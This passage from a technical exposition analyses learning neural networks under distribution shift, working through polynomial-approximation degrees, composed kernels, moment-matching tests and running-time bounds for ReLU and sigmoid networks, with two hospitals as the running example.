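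Chandrasekaran and colleagues bound this growth with a lemma from Goel and colleagues. If a one-variable polynomial of degree ℓ stays between −b and b on the unit interval, its squared coefficients add up to at most b²·2^(O(ℓ)). The polynomial for the ReLU stays below 1 + ε, so B is at most 2^(O(ℓ)). With ℓ of order 1/ε, the exponential factors combine into 2^(O(1/ε)), which gives the stated running time.

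The lemma applies to polynomials in one variable, and p(w·x) is a polynomial in the single variable w·x. For a layer of k units with general Lipschitz activations, the paper's bound on B is (k + ℓ)^(O(ℓ)). With that weaker bound, the exponent for a single ReLU would have been (1/ε)·log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

The verification sample shows the effect of the degree ℓ most clearly, because its formula contains the factor (4C·log(4/δ))^(4ℓ+1). An excess error of 0.1 requires an approximation within 0.02. A line (degree 1) is enough for one sigmoid, while a ReLU needs degree 8. With C = 1, δ = 0.1 and logarithms to base 2, the factor is about 4 × 10⁶ for the sigmoid, 7 × 10⁴³ for the ReLU, and 10⁷⁴⁵ at degree 140.

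The exponential dependence on 1/ε appears even without distribution shift. In that setting, Goel and colleagues learn a ReLU in time 2^(O(1/ε)) times a polynomial in the number of features, for any distribution on the unit sphere. They left open whether the dependence on ε can be improved.

### When the running time is polynomial

A running time of 2^(c/ε), for some constant c, is polynomial in d as long as ε does not shrink too fast while d grows. If ε = 1/log₂ d, then

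2^(c/ε) = 2^(c·log₂ d) = d^c,

which is a fixed power of d. If ε = 1/(log₂ d)², the result is d^(c·log₂ d), whose exponent keeps growing. The learner therefore runs in polynomial time when ε is at least of order 1/log d, and the bound is no longer polynomial once ε falls below that order.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues print the condition backwards, as ε < 1/log d, both beside their list of results and after the corollary on ReLUs. The conference version has the same error in both places. The inequality must be reversed because a smaller ε makes 2^(1/ε) larger. They describe the earlier work correctly, as learning "up to error O(1/log(d))" in polynomial time, and Goel and colleagues state the condition as ε = Ω(1/log n), where n is the number of features.

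The threshold falls very slowly as the number of features grows. With the constants set to one, it is 0.10 for a thousand features and 0.05 for a million. For it to reach 0.01, the hospitals would have to record 2¹⁰⁰ features per patient, or about 10³⁰. The threshold falls only because more features raise the amount of computation that counts as polynomial, not because they make the ReLU easier to approximate. At ε = 0.10, the threshold for a thousand features, the quadratic with error 1/16 is already accurate enough, so the hospitals could list all its products (about half a million) and do without the kernel. The polynomial-time result describes how the running time scales, but for data of ordinary size it covers little more than fitting a quadratic.

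### What a better polynomial could change

Bernstein's theorem gives a lower bound as well as an upper one, so no polynomial of lower degree can rescue this method. Working with d variables does not help, because on the line x = u·w, where w has length 1, any polynomial in d variables becomes a polynomial in u of the same degree or less, which still has to approximate max(0, u).

Smoothing the corner first doesn't lower the required degree either. If a smooth function lies within ε/2 of the ReLU and a polynomial lies within ε/2 of the smooth function, then the polynomial lies within ε of the ReLU, so it still needs a degree of about 0.14/ε. A smooth function that close to the ReLU must bend very sharply.

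One might still hope for a polynomial of higher degree with small coefficients, since B enters the sample size so heavily. A short calculation rules this out. Let p be a polynomial of any degree that stays within ε of the ReLU on the unit interval, and let its squared coefficients add up to B. Between −1/2 and 1/2, high powers are tiny, and all terms of p above degree n together contribute at most √B/2ⁿ. Without them, p becomes a polynomial of degree n within ε + √B/2ⁿ of the ReLU on this shorter interval, where the best possible error is about 0.07/n. For n = 0.035/ε the best possible error is 2ε, so √B/2ⁿ must be at least about ε, and therefore

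B ≥ ε² · 2^(0.07/ε), approximately.

At ε = 0.001 this is about 10¹⁵. The constant in the exponent is probably far from optimal, but the bound on B is exponential in 1/ε for every polynomial, so this exponential dependence is unavoidable with the multinomial kernel.

So far, we have considered the largest error anywhere in the ball. The average error can be smaller, because a polynomial of degree ℓ is off by about 1/ℓ only on a stretch of length about 1/ℓ around the kink. If the values of w·x are spread evenly over the interval, the best polynomial has a root mean square error of order ℓ^(−3/2), so a degree of order ε^(−2/3) is enough to reduce that error to ε. The proof cannot use this directly, because w·x might be at the kink for all of B's patients. But the learner examines B's records and could refuse in that case.

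Earlier TDS learners for classifiers take a similar approach, using sandwiching polynomials. One polynomial lies above the function everywhere and another lies below it, and the average gap between them is small on A's inputs. Because the gap is itself a polynomial, comparing moments can confirm that it is also small on B's inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that no direct relationship is known between the degrees that the two kinds of approximation require. For a ReLU, sandwiching would probably also require assuming that A's inputs do not concentrate near the kink, an assumption their result does not need.

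Ratios of polynomials can approximate the corner in a ReLU at a much lower degree than polynomials can. *Best uniform rational approximation of x^α on [0,1]* traces the study of ratios for this purpose to a 1964 result of Newman. The best error for |u| falls roughly like e^(−π√n) when numerator and denominator have degree n, and a ratio with n = 8 comes within 0.001 of the ReLU, where a polynomial needs degree 140. But the denominator depends on w, which the learner doesn't know, so these ratios are not all combinations of one fixed list of features, as polynomials in w·x are. Both the fit and the test for shift rely on having such a list.

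A method might also avoid polynomial approximation altogether, for instance by searching for w directly, and Bernstein's theorem would not apply to it. Only a hardness result for all algorithms, or for some broad class of them, could show that the exponential complexity comes from the ReLU rather than from the use of polynomials.

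## Deeper networks on bounded data: what depth costs

In a network with several hidden layers, each layer's outputs feed into the next. Chandrasekaran and colleagues certify these networks with the same learner they use for one hidden layer, under the same conditions on hospital A's inputs and on the labels. The learner fits a polynomial, so depth matters only because it affects the degree ℓ a polynomial needs to approximate the network.

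They bound this degree in two ways. For networks with any Lipschitz activation, including the ReLU, they work out how steep the whole network can be, then approximate the network by a polynomial in one step. For sigmoid networks, they replace the sigmoids with polynomials one layer at a time. Both bounds grow at least exponentially with depth, and the running time is exponential in the degree.

### How steep a deep network can be

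Suppose two inputs are a distance s apart and every weight vector in the first layer has length at most 1. The difference between the inputs passes through the network as follows.

1. Each of the k units in the first layer receives values that differ by at most s. Together the k differences form a vector of length at most √k·s.
2. The activation function multiplies each difference by at most L.
3. The next weight matrix multiplies the length of the vector by at most W, because no matrix stretches a vector by more than the sum of its absolute entries.

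Steps 2 and 3 occur t − 1 times, so the output changes by at most √k·(WL)ᵗ⁻¹·s.

The factor √k comes from measuring the differences in a layer by the Euclidean length of their vector, and using the largest single difference instead removes it. In the first layer, the largest difference is at most s. If the absolute values of each later unit's incoming weights sum to at most W, the largest difference grows by a factor of at most WL per layer. The output then changes by at most (WL)ᵗ⁻¹·s, however wide the layers are. For k = 4, removing the factor would halve every degree that follows from the lemma.

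The published definition of W adds up the weights of all layers after the first, but the proof only requires each layer's weights to sum to at most W. If the total over all t − 1 layers is W, the product of the layers' sums is at most (W/(t − 1))ᵗ⁻¹. For W = 2, this bound is 2, 1 and 0.30 at depths 2, 3 and 4, so with a fixed total, extra layers make the network flatter. The steepness grows exponentially with depth only if each layer's weights may sum to W. From here on, W therefore bounds the sum of the weights in each layer.

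With that meaning, some networks are as steep as (WL)ᵗ⁻¹. A chain with one ReLU unit per hidden layer and weight W on each later connection computes Wᵗ⁻¹·max(0, w·x). By Bernstein's theorem, a polynomial needs degree of about 0.14·Wᵗ⁻¹/ε to stay within ε of this function on the unit ball. So no polynomial construction for ReLU networks can avoid a degree exponential in depth when W is greater than 1. The hardness results address whether an algorithm that doesn't use polynomials could avoid this exponential dependence.

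### One polynomial for the whole network

The network's output depends on the input only through the k numbers in V₁x, so the polynomial needs k variables instead of d. Newman and Shapiro extended Jackson's theorem to several variables in 1964. If a function of k variables has steepness Λ, some polynomial of degree of order ΛRk/ε stays within ε of it throughout the ball of radius R. Inserting the lemma's bound for Λ gives

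ℓ of order (WL)ᵗ⁻¹ · R · k√k / ε.

A constructive proof shows where the factor k comes from. The proof writes each variable as the cosine of an angle, which makes the function periodic, and replaces the function's value at each point with a weighted average over nearby points. In *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024), the weights are a product of narrow bumps, one for each variable. Each bump is a trigonometric polynomial, so the average is too, and it turns back into an ordinary polynomial in the original variables. A bump of degree n is about 1/n wide, so averaging over k angles moves the point by up to about k/n, and the function's value by about Λk/n.

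The constant factor is not small. *Moments Finiteness Problem and Center Problem for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2013) gives an explicit version for a cube, in which degree n in each of the k variables guarantees an error of at most πkΛ/n. For one hidden layer with k = 4 and WL = 2, the lemma gives Λ = 4. An error of 0.1 then requires degree 503 in each of the four variables, while the formula for ℓ with its constant set to one gives a total degree of 160. Ganzburg's version, quoted in *Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2009), has k√k in place of k.

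Because B can be as large as (k + ℓ)^(O(ℓ)) when there are several units, the running time that Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtain contains the factor

(2R(k + ℓ))^(O(ℓ)).

With k = 4, WL = 2, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the degree ℓ is 160 at depth 2 and doubles with each additional layer. Even without the constant in the exponent, (k + ℓ)^ℓ is about 10³⁵⁴ at depth 2, 10⁸⁰³ at depth 3 and 10¹⁷⁹⁸ at depth 4. The running-time bound is doubly exponential in depth whenever WL is greater than 1.

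A network with one hidden layer can be approximated one unit at a time, which needs a lower degree than treating the whole network as one function of k variables. Each unit depends on one number, wⱼ·x, and a polynomial in that number alone can approximate it to within ε/W. The degree is then of order WLR/ε, with no factor of k. With W = 2 and ε = 0.1, degree 4 is enough for any number of ReLU units, compared with 160 for four units when the network is treated as one function. Goel and colleagues learned one-layer ReLU networks this way in the setting without shift. The general theorem for the TDS learner applies to any polynomial approximation with a short enough coefficient vector, including this one, so the running time for one hidden layer no longer depends exponentially on k.

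In deeper ReLU networks, neither route always gives the lower degree. Replacing the units with polynomials layer by layer multiplies the layers' degrees, so 1/ε appears to the power t − 1. At depth 3, with W = 2, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and constants set to one, the analysis of Goel and colleagues requires degree 160 in each of the two hidden layers, for a total of 25,600. The multivariate Jackson theorem gives 320 for k = 4, but its bound is larger once the first layer has more than about 75 units.

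### Sigmoid networks, one layer at a time

Sigmoids suit the layer-by-layer route better, because the degree for each layer grows only with log(1/ε). Let q₁, …, qₜ₋₁ be polynomials that approximate the sigmoid, one for each hidden layer. The approximating network has the same weights as the original:

p₁(x) = V₁x, and then pᵢ(x) = Vᵢ qᵢ₋₁(pᵢ₋₁(x)) for i = 2, …, t.

Its output pₜ(x) is a polynomial in x. Composing polynomials multiplies their degrees (a cubic of a cubic has degree 9), so the total degree is the product of the degrees of q₁, …, qₜ₋₁.

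Errors from early layers pass through all later ones. Suppose the approximate inputs to a hidden layer are off by at most e, and the layer's polynomial is within η of the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the layer's outputs are off by at most e/4 + η, and the inputs to the next layer by at most

W·(e/4 + η).

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the simpler bound W·(e + η) and choose η = ε/(2W)ᵗ. The allowed error can then grow by a factor of 2W per layer and still end at ε. For example, if W = 2, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, then η is about 0.0016. The first weight matrix introduces no error, the inputs to the second hidden layer are off by at most 0.003, and the output is off by at most 0.01.

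The other requirement is that each polynomial is accurate over the whole range of values its units receive. In the first hidden layer this range is −R to R, so q₁ needs degree of order R·t·log(RW/ε). In every later layer the units receive weighted sums of sigmoid outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to at most W. The inputs therefore lie between −W and W however large R is. An interval from −2W to 2W leaves room for the approximation error, and degree of order W·t·log(W/ε) is enough there. Multiplying the t − 1 degrees gives

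ℓ of order R·log R · Wᵗ⁻² · (t·log(W/ε))ᵗ⁻¹.

The earlier analysis by Goel and colleagues used one bound for the inputs of all units in all layers. If that bound grows with R, so does the degree of every layer, and the total degree contains a factor of Rᵗ⁻¹ for depth t. For R = 10 and depth 4, that factor is 1,000, compared with R·log R, or about 23, in the newer analysis. On a ball of fixed radius the difference is only a constant, but for unbounded data R must grow as ε shrinks, so the almost linear dependence is essential.

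### A kernel for composed polynomials

The learner also needs a kernel in which these composed polynomials have short coefficient vectors. The multinomial kernel of degree ℓ₁ corresponds to the list of all products of up to ℓ₁ coordinates. The composed multinomial kernel treats the entries of that list as new coordinates and lists all products of up to ℓ₂ of them, and so on, once for each hidden layer. To evaluate it, the computer starts with K₀ = x·z and repeats

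Kᵢ = 1 + Kᵢ₋₁ + Kᵢ₋₁² + … + Kᵢ₋₁^(ℓᵢ).

With two hidden layers, a cubic for each layer, and x·z = 0.5, K₁ is 1.875 and K₂ is about 12.98. For d = 100 input features, the corresponding list has about 10¹⁸ entries.

The ordinary multinomial kernel of degree 9 can represent the same polynomials. But the composed kernel has a separate entry for each way in which a product can arise from the layers, and this makes the length of the coefficient vector easy to follow. If a unit's input has a vector of squared length S, and the unit applies a polynomial with coefficients β₀, β₁, …, then its output has a vector of squared length

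β₀² + β₁²·S + β₂²·S² + …

Taking a weighted sum of such outputs multiplies the squared length by at most W². For W = 2 and the sigmoid's cubic approximation 1/2 + u/4 − u³/48, the squared length is 1.25 after one hidden layer and 1.32 after two. In general, the proof allows B to grow exponentially with the degree, because closer approximations over wider intervals have larger coefficients.

However, the largest value A of K(x, x) is higher for the composed kernel. On the unit ball, A is 85 for the composed kernel with two cubics and 10 for the multinomial kernel of degree 9. The published general bound on A is far looser, at 2³⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, for the composed kernel.

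The idea of composing kernels comes from *ℓ₁-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Lee and Jordan, 2015), which studied learning without shift. Its kernel is 1/(2 − x·z) for one hidden layer, and each further layer replaces x·z with the previous kernel value. This kernel corresponds to an infinite list of products, so the activation function must equal a power series, which rules out the ReLU. The paper's bound on the length of the coefficient vector also grows much faster with depth. For a sigmoid-like curve built from the error function and weights that sum to at most 3 per unit, the bound is about 10²⁷ for one hidden layer and has more than 10⁵⁴ digits for two. Goel and colleagues replaced the power series with polynomials of finite degree, which lowered the bound and allowed the ReLU.

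Such bounds can greatly overstate how hard fitting is. Zhang and colleagues found their kernel method comparable with standard ways of training networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, and on variants of it. However, they did not test for distribution shift, and the TDS learner's test needs far more data than its fit.

### The degrees in numbers

The table gives the bounds on ℓ for R = 1, with all constants set to one and the factor R·log R omitted. For bounds that depend on the width, the first layer has k = 4 units.

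| Bound | ε | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network, WL = 2 | 0.1 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Sigmoid network, W = 2, composed polynomials | 0.1 | 6 | 160 | 6,900 |
| Sigmoid network, W = 2, Lipschitz bound with L = 1/4 | 0.1 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Lipschitz network, WL = 2 | 0.0001 | 160,000 | 320,000 | 640,000 |
| Sigmoid network, W = 2, composed polynomials | 0.0001 | 20 | 1,800 | 250,000 |
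| Sigmoid network, W = 2, Lipschitz bound with L = 1/4 | 0.0001 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Dividing ε by 1,000 multiplies the Lipschitz bounds by 1,000. The composed bound grows only as a power of log(1/ε), so the same change multiplies it by about 3 at depth 2 and 36 at depth 4. The composed bound is therefore better when high accuracy is needed and the network has few layers.

A sigmoid network is also a Lipschitz network with L = 1/4, so we can use whichever bound is lower. With W = 2, WL is 1/2 and the Lipschitz bound halves with every layer. At depth 4, the composed bound is lower only when ε is below about one in a million. With W = 8, WL is 2, so the rows for Lipschitz networks apply. At depth 4, the composed bound is then 340,000 for ε = 0.1 and 5.9 million for ε = 0.0001, so the Lipschitz bound is lower in both cases.

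For small weights, all these numbers are far larger than the degree needed. With W = 2, R = 1 and ε = 0.1 again, the best line is within 0.005 of the sigmoid in the first hidden layer. Units in later layers receive values between −2 and 2, where the best line is within 0.028. Replacing every sigmoid by its line turns the network into a linear function. By the rule W·(e/4 + η), this function is within 0.01 of the network at depth 2, about 0.06 at depth 3 and about 0.09 at depth 4. From depth 5 on, even a constant is close enough, because the output differs from its value at the centre of the ball by at most (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625.

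So degree 1 is enough at depth 4, where the composed bound gives degree 6,900. With C = 1 and δ = 0.1, this reduces the factor (4C·log(4/δ))^(4ℓ+1) in the verification sample size from a number with more than 36,000 digits to a value of about 4 million. But the factor is this small only because the network is almost linear, and hospital A could have used linear regression with nearly the same result. A sigmoid network can become steeper with depth only if W is greater than 4.

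### What "constant depth" hides

Chandrasekaran and colleagues summarise the running time for sigmoid networks of depth t as

poly(d, M) · 2^(O((log(1/ε))ᵗ⁻¹)).

At depth 2 the bound is polynomial in 1/ε. At depth 3, with a second hidden layer, the exponent becomes the square of log(1/ε), so the bound grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε. As with a single ReLU, the bound is polynomial in the number of features d only when ε is above a threshold. With constants set to one and a thousand features, the threshold is about 0.11 at depth 3, close to the 0.10 for a single ReLU, and about 0.22 at depth 4. With a million features, it is about 0.05 at depth 3 and 0.15 at depth 4.

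The summary treats all relevant network parameters as constants, which the O in the exponent absorbs. These constants include the factor tᵗ⁻¹·Wᵗ⁻² from the degree. For W = 2, this factor is 2 at depth 2, 18 at depth 3, 256 at depth 4 and about 2.6 × 10¹¹ at depth 10. The bound on A adds a further factor of 2ᵗ to the exponent. In the corresponding summary for Lipschitz networks, the exponent contains 2ᵗ⁻¹, which matches (WL)ᵗ⁻¹ for WL = 2. With WL = 10, each additional layer would multiply the degree by ten. "Any constant depth" therefore describes how the running time scales with d and ε for a fixed network size, and does not imply that a ten-layer network is computationally feasible.

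Width matters less directly. The number of units in the first layer enters the bound for Lipschitz networks, because it sets the number of variables, but not the bound for sigmoid networks. The widths of later layers appear in neither bound. Width still matters through W, which limits the sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights, because this sum can be large in a wide layer even if each weight is small. If a unit has 1,000 incoming weights with an average absolute value of 0.05, the sum is 50. With W = 50 and ε = 0.1, the composed bound at depth 4 is about 38 million.

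## Unbounded inputs and labels: testing by moments

The learner for bounded data requires all of hospital A's inputs to lie inside a ball of radius R, and it rejects as soon as it finds one of hospital B's inputs outside. Many common data distributions do not fit inside any ball. A Gaussian feature, for example, is more than 5 standard deviations from its mean for only about one patient in 1.7 million, but it can take arbitrarily large values. For such inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a second algorithm, which compares the moments of the two hospitals' inputs one by one. It also covers networks of any constant depth, but it takes much longer.

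### How thin the tails must be

The algorithm needs a condition on A's inputs that makes extreme values rare. A distribution is γ-strictly subexponential, for some γ above 0 and at most 1, if there is a constant C > 0 such that

Pr[|w·x| > u] ≤ e^(−C·u^(1+γ))

for every vector w of length 1 and every u ≥ 0. A standard Gaussian satisfies this with γ = 1 and C = 1/2. The Laplace distribution, whose tails fall like e^(−u), would need γ = 0 and does not qualify.

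Taken literally, the definition also excludes a yes-or-no feature coded as 1 and −1, because at u = 1/2 the probability on the left is 1 while the right side is below 1. Adding a factor of 2 in front of the exponential fixes this and changes nothing important in the proofs. Every bounded distribution then satisfies the definition with γ = 1.

Any method that relies on polynomials and moments needs a condition of roughly this kind. Lubinsky's *A Survey of Weighted Polynomial Approximation with Exponential Weights* (2007) considers densities proportional to e^(−|x|^α). If α is at least 1, polynomials can approximate every function with a finite mean square, and the moments determine the distribution. If α is below 1, both statements fail. Some other distribution then has exactly the same moments, and if B's inputs followed it, comparing moments could not distinguish them from A's. Chandrasekaran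 and colleagues require α to be strictly above 1, so among the cases where both statements hold, their condition excludes only α = 1.

### Balancing radius, degree and tails

A polynomial that fits a network well inside a ball can take very large values outside it. In one variable, a polynomial of degree 8 that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −5 to 5 can reach 18,817 at 10. A larger ball leaves fewer inputs outside, but it requires a higher-degree polynomial, which grows faster there.

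Suppose the weighted sum w·x of a single ReLU is a standard Gaussian and the allowed error is 0.1. A polynomial of degree 6 approximates the ReLU well enough on the interval from −4 to 4. Outside that interval, a polynomial of this degree and size could grow fast enough to leave a root mean square of up to 0.26, which is too much. On the interval from −5 to 5, the polynomial needs degree 8 and can grow faster, but the bound falls to 0.05 because values of w·x outside this interval are so rare.

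Whether a larger radius always helps depends on how the degree ℓ grows with R. At distance 2R from the origin, a one-variable polynomial can be almost 4^ℓ times as large as inside the interval, so its square can be almost 16^ℓ times as large. The probability of going that far is at most e^(−C(2R)^(1+γ)). The product of the two is small if

C·(2R)^(1+γ) is well above 2.8·ℓ.

If ℓ grows like R·log R, the left side eventually exceeds the right for every positive γ. If ℓ grew like R², the left side would grow at the same rate even with Gaussian tails, and which side was larger would depend on constants. With Laplace tails, the left side grows only like R, more slowly than R·log R.

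This is why the degree must grow almost linearly in R, as it does in the bounds for Lipschitz networks and the newer bounds for sigmoid networks. The older sigmoid bound has a factor of Rᵗ⁻¹, so it can grow too fast from depth 4 on, even for Gaussian inputs.

The degree has the form ℓ = R·log R·g(ε), where g depends only on the class and the allowed error. The inequality then requires R to be of order g(ε)^(1/γ), up to logarithmic factors. For a ReLU, g(ε) is about 1/ε, so with ε = 0.1 and constants set to one, R is about 10 for γ = 1 and about 10¹⁰ for γ = 0.1. R and the degree both rise steeply as the tails approach exponential ones.

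For Gaussian inputs and a single ReLU, R of order 1/ε gives a degree of order 1/ε², again up to logarithms. Bounding only the average error requires a lower degree. *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) shows that the lowest degree with root mean square error ε under a Gaussian is of order ε^(−4/3). The higher degree comes from requiring the approximation to hold at every point of the ball, whatever B's inputs are.

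### The algorithm

The method originated in learning without shift. In *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022), a tester checks whether the moments of a sample match those of an assumed distribution, such as a Gaussian, and a learner then fits a polynomial. Klivans and colleagues turned this into a distribution-shift test for classifiers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapt it to regression as follows.

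1. **Samples.** Draw labelled examples S from hospital A and unlabelled inputs S′ from hospital B.
2. **Moments.** For every product of up to 2·max(ℓ, n) coordinates, repeats included, compute its average over S′. The number n is 2·log(22M/ε), where M is the label bound.
3. **Test.** If any of these averages differs from its value under the training distribution by more than a tolerance Δ, reject.
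4. **Fit.** Otherwise, find the polynomial p̂ of degree at most ℓ that has the lowest squared error on A's outcomes, with every coefficient between −b and b.
5. **Output.** Accept and output p̂, clipped to the range from −M to M.

The published version compares B's averages with the exact training moments. A hospital with only samples would have to estimate the training moments too, and the lemma that bounds the sampling error at B also applies at A.

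The limit b lets the comparison use differences instead of the ratio that the kernel method needed. If all moments up to order 2ℓ agree to within Δ, then for any two polynomials of degree ℓ that satisfy this limit, the mean squared difference at B is within 4b²·d^(2ℓ)·Δ of its value at A. A difference of averages, unlike a ratio, stays stable when a feature is rare, so the algorithm doesn't need hypercontractivity.

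### Why matching moments are enough

As before, let f\* be the best joint function, and let p\* be a polynomial that approximates it inside the ball. The learner knows neither. The proof bounds the distance from the output to f\* at B in three parts.

**From f\* to p\* at B.** Inside the ball the two differ by at most ε. Outside, p\* may be huge, but after clipping the two differ by at most 2M. It is therefore enough that few of B's inputs lie outside, and the moments certify this through Markov's inequality. If z is the length of the vector of first-layer values, then

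Pr[z > R] ≤ E[z²ⁿ] / R²ⁿ.

If the moments match, the average of z²ⁿ at B must be close to its average at A, because z²ⁿ is a polynomial in the input. The average at A is small because the tails there are thin.

A Gaussian weighted sum has second moment 1, so for R = 5, Markov's inequality with n = 1 allows up to 4% of B's inputs to fall outside the interval. The tenth moment is 945, so with n = 5 the limit is 945/5¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. With n = 10 it is about 7 in a million. The weighted sums that f\* uses are unknown, but the moments of the inputs determine the moments of every weighted sum, so one test covers them all.

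**From p\* to p̂ at B.** The transfer lemma shows that these two polynomials are about as far apart at B as at A.

The polynomial p̂ fits A's outcomes at least as well as a polynomial close to the best function in the class. The polynomial p\* fits them about as well as f\* does, if its large values outside the ball contribute little. To keep that contribution small, the proof relies on the balance between the tails and the polynomial's degree. It can't use clipping, because the transfer lemma applies only to unclipped polynomials.

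The last part makes the certificate depend on A's tails. If A's inputs have heavier tails than assumed, the learner may accept even though the error bound is false. On bounded data, a violation of hypercontractivity could cause only an unnecessary rejection.

Completeness requires samples large enough that all the averages are within Δ of their true values. The learner then accepts with high probability if the two input distributions are equal.

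Low error at B does not require matching moments. Suppose some feature is spread evenly from −1 to 1 among A's patients and from 0 to 1 among B's. The mean is 0 at A and 0.5 at B, so the learner rejects. But no kind of patient is more than twice as common at B as at A, so the mean squared distance between any two functions is at most twice as large at B. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* uses a similar example to explain why a learner that discards individual test inputs cannot require matching averages. Its method for classifiers only requires that certain averages at B be at most a fixed multiple of those at A, and that multiple appears in the error bound.

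### The running time

The general theorem covers any class whose functions depend on the input through at most k weighted sums, as a network with k first-layer units does. It assumes strictly subexponential training inputs, labels between −M and M, and polynomial approximations of degree R·log R·g(ε). The algorithm is then a TDS learner with excess error 5ε. Its running time is polynomial in d^s, 1/ε and log(1/δ)^ℓ, where

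s = (k · g(ε) · log r · log(M/ε))^(O(1/γ))

and r is the largest absolute value that a function in the class takes inside the ball. For networks of depth t, this gives

- sigmoid networks: s = (k · log M · Wᵗ⁻² · (t·log(W/ε))ᵗ⁻¹)^(O(1/γ)),
- Lipschitz networks: s = (k · log M · (WL)ᵗ⁻¹/ε)^(O(1/γ)).

The table compares these times with those for bounded data, treating γ, W, L and the depth as constants.

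| Class | Bounded inputs | Strictly subexponential inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoids | poly(d, M, 1/ε) | d^poly(k, log(M/ε)) |
| Single ReLU | poly(d, M) · 2^O(1/ε) | d^poly(log M, 1/ε) |
| Sigmoid network of depth t | poly(d, M) · 2^O((log(1/ε))ᵗ⁻¹) | d^poly(k, log M, (log(1/ε))ᵗ⁻¹) |

With unbounded inputs and labels, the terms in ε appear in the exponent of d, rather than in the exponent of a constant as they do on bounded data. For fixed ε and network size, the running time is still polynomial in d, but requiring more accuracy raises the power. The learner for one hidden layer of sigmoids is no longer polynomial in 1/ε, and the ReLU learner is no longer polynomial in d when ε shrinks like 1/log d.

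Width now matters for sigmoid networks too, because the ball contains the vector of all k first-layer values, and one of them is more likely to be large as k grows. With one hidden layer, approximating each unit separately would probably reduce the dependence on width to a logarithm of k, because each polynomial would depend on a single weighted sum.

The number of moments is large even for small problems. Polynomials of degree 5 require moments of order up to 10, and with d = 100 features there are about 4.7 × 10¹³ of these. Storing them at eight bytes each takes about 375 terabytes. The ReLU example above has degree 8, so it requires moments of order up to 16, of which there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁹.

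The published algorithm always compares moments beyond order 10, because it also needs high moments to apply Markov's inequality. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, n is about 11 if the logarithm is natural. The learner must then compare moments up to order 22, about 10²⁴ of them, even to fit a straight line.

The tolerance is even more demanding. The published formula is

Δ = (ε/11)² / (4b²·d^(2ℓn)), with b = r·(2(k + ℓ))^(3ℓ).

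For ℓ = 5, k = 1 and r = 1, with the other values as before, Δ is about 10⁻²⁵³. The proof also works with a much looser tolerance of about 10⁻⁵⁷, which is enough for both the transfer lemma and Markov's inequality. But the sample size grows with 1/Δ², so neither version could run on real data.

### Why the kernel does not help

The kernel saves work only if the reference sample is of moderate size, and that size grows with the fourth power of A, the largest value of K(x, x). A Gaussian input with 100 independent standard features has a length of about 10, so x·x is about 100. For degree 5,

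K(x, x) = 1 + 100 + 100² + … + 100⁵ ≈ 10¹⁰.

There are only about 97 million different products of degree at most 5, so the kernel method would need far more features than there are products. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the same reason in general terms, saying that the reference features would not be significantly fewer than the products.

Rescaling the inputs to length 1 does not avoid the problem, because the weight vectors would have to be ten times as long to compute the same function, and the coefficients of the approximating polynomial would grow too.

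### Weaker conditions than for classifiers

Earlier work on classifiers assumed anti-concentration, meaning that A's inputs do not concentrate in thin regions. The learner does not need this assumption for a Lipschitz network, because the network's output has no jumps. Chandrasekaran and colleagues can therefore allow features that are constant, exact copies of each other or restricted to a few values, all of which are common in medical records.

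The analysis also shows that, without shift, a single ReLU can be learned agnostically in time d^poly(1/ε) for every strictly subexponential input distribution. The regression step alone is enough. The polynomial it fits does at least as well on the training data as one close to the best ReLU, so it achieves error opt plus a multiple of ε. The TDS guarantee is too weak for agnostic learning because it gives only 3·opt + ε without shift.

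Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that earlier upper bounds of this kind worked only for Gaussian inputs, citing *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues, 2020). *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* (2020) describes the algorithm from that paper as the fastest then known for error opt + ε with Gaussian inputs. However, *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* also proves a bound for all subgaussian inputs, whose tails are at least as thin as a Gaussian's up to scale. The squared error is at most (1 + η) times the lowest possible one plus ε, and the running time has d raised to the power 1/η³.

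They state this for constant η. If the bound also holds when η shrinks with ε, setting η = ε gives a running time of the form d^poly(1/ε) for subgaussian inputs as well. The clearly new cases would then be the distributions with tails between Gaussian and exponential. Statistical query algorithms require an exponent that grows with 1/ε, even with Gaussian inputs.

### Labels without a fixed limit

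So far the labels at both hospitals have stayed between −M and M. Scores have such a bound, but the cost of a treatment has no natural maximum. A limit on the average squared cost, E[y²] ≤ Y, is not enough, even though the error is itself the root of an average square. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove this even for linear functions w·x with w of length at most 1.

Their proof uses three distributions. Fix a vector w of length 1 and a small probability p.

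| Distribution | With probability 1 − p | With probability p |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | input 0, label 0 | input 0, label 0 |
| D₂ | input 0, label 0 | input √(Y/p)·w, label √(Y/p) |
| D₃ | input 0, label 0 | input √(Y/p)·w, label 0 |

Hospital A's data come from D₁, and Hospital B's come from either D₂ or D₃. With Y = 1 and p = 10⁻⁶, one patient in a million at B has an input of length 1,000, and that patient's treatment costs 1,000 under D₂ and nothing under D₃. The average squared cost is p·1,000² = 1 under D₂ and 0 under D₃, so both are within the limit.

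If the learner draws 1,000 inputs from B, the chance that they include a rare patient is at most 0.1%. If they include none, all inputs from both hospitals are 0, and completeness requires the learner to accept in nearly every run. Both opt and λ are zero for either pair of distributions, because w·x fits all labels of D₁ and D₂, and the zero function fits all labels of D₁ and D₃. The certificate therefore guarantees an error of at most ε.

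Let v be the prediction for the rare patient. The error at B is √p·|v − 1,000| in the first case and √p·|v| in the second. Since √p is 1/1,000, the two errors sum to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot guarantee an excess error below 0.5.

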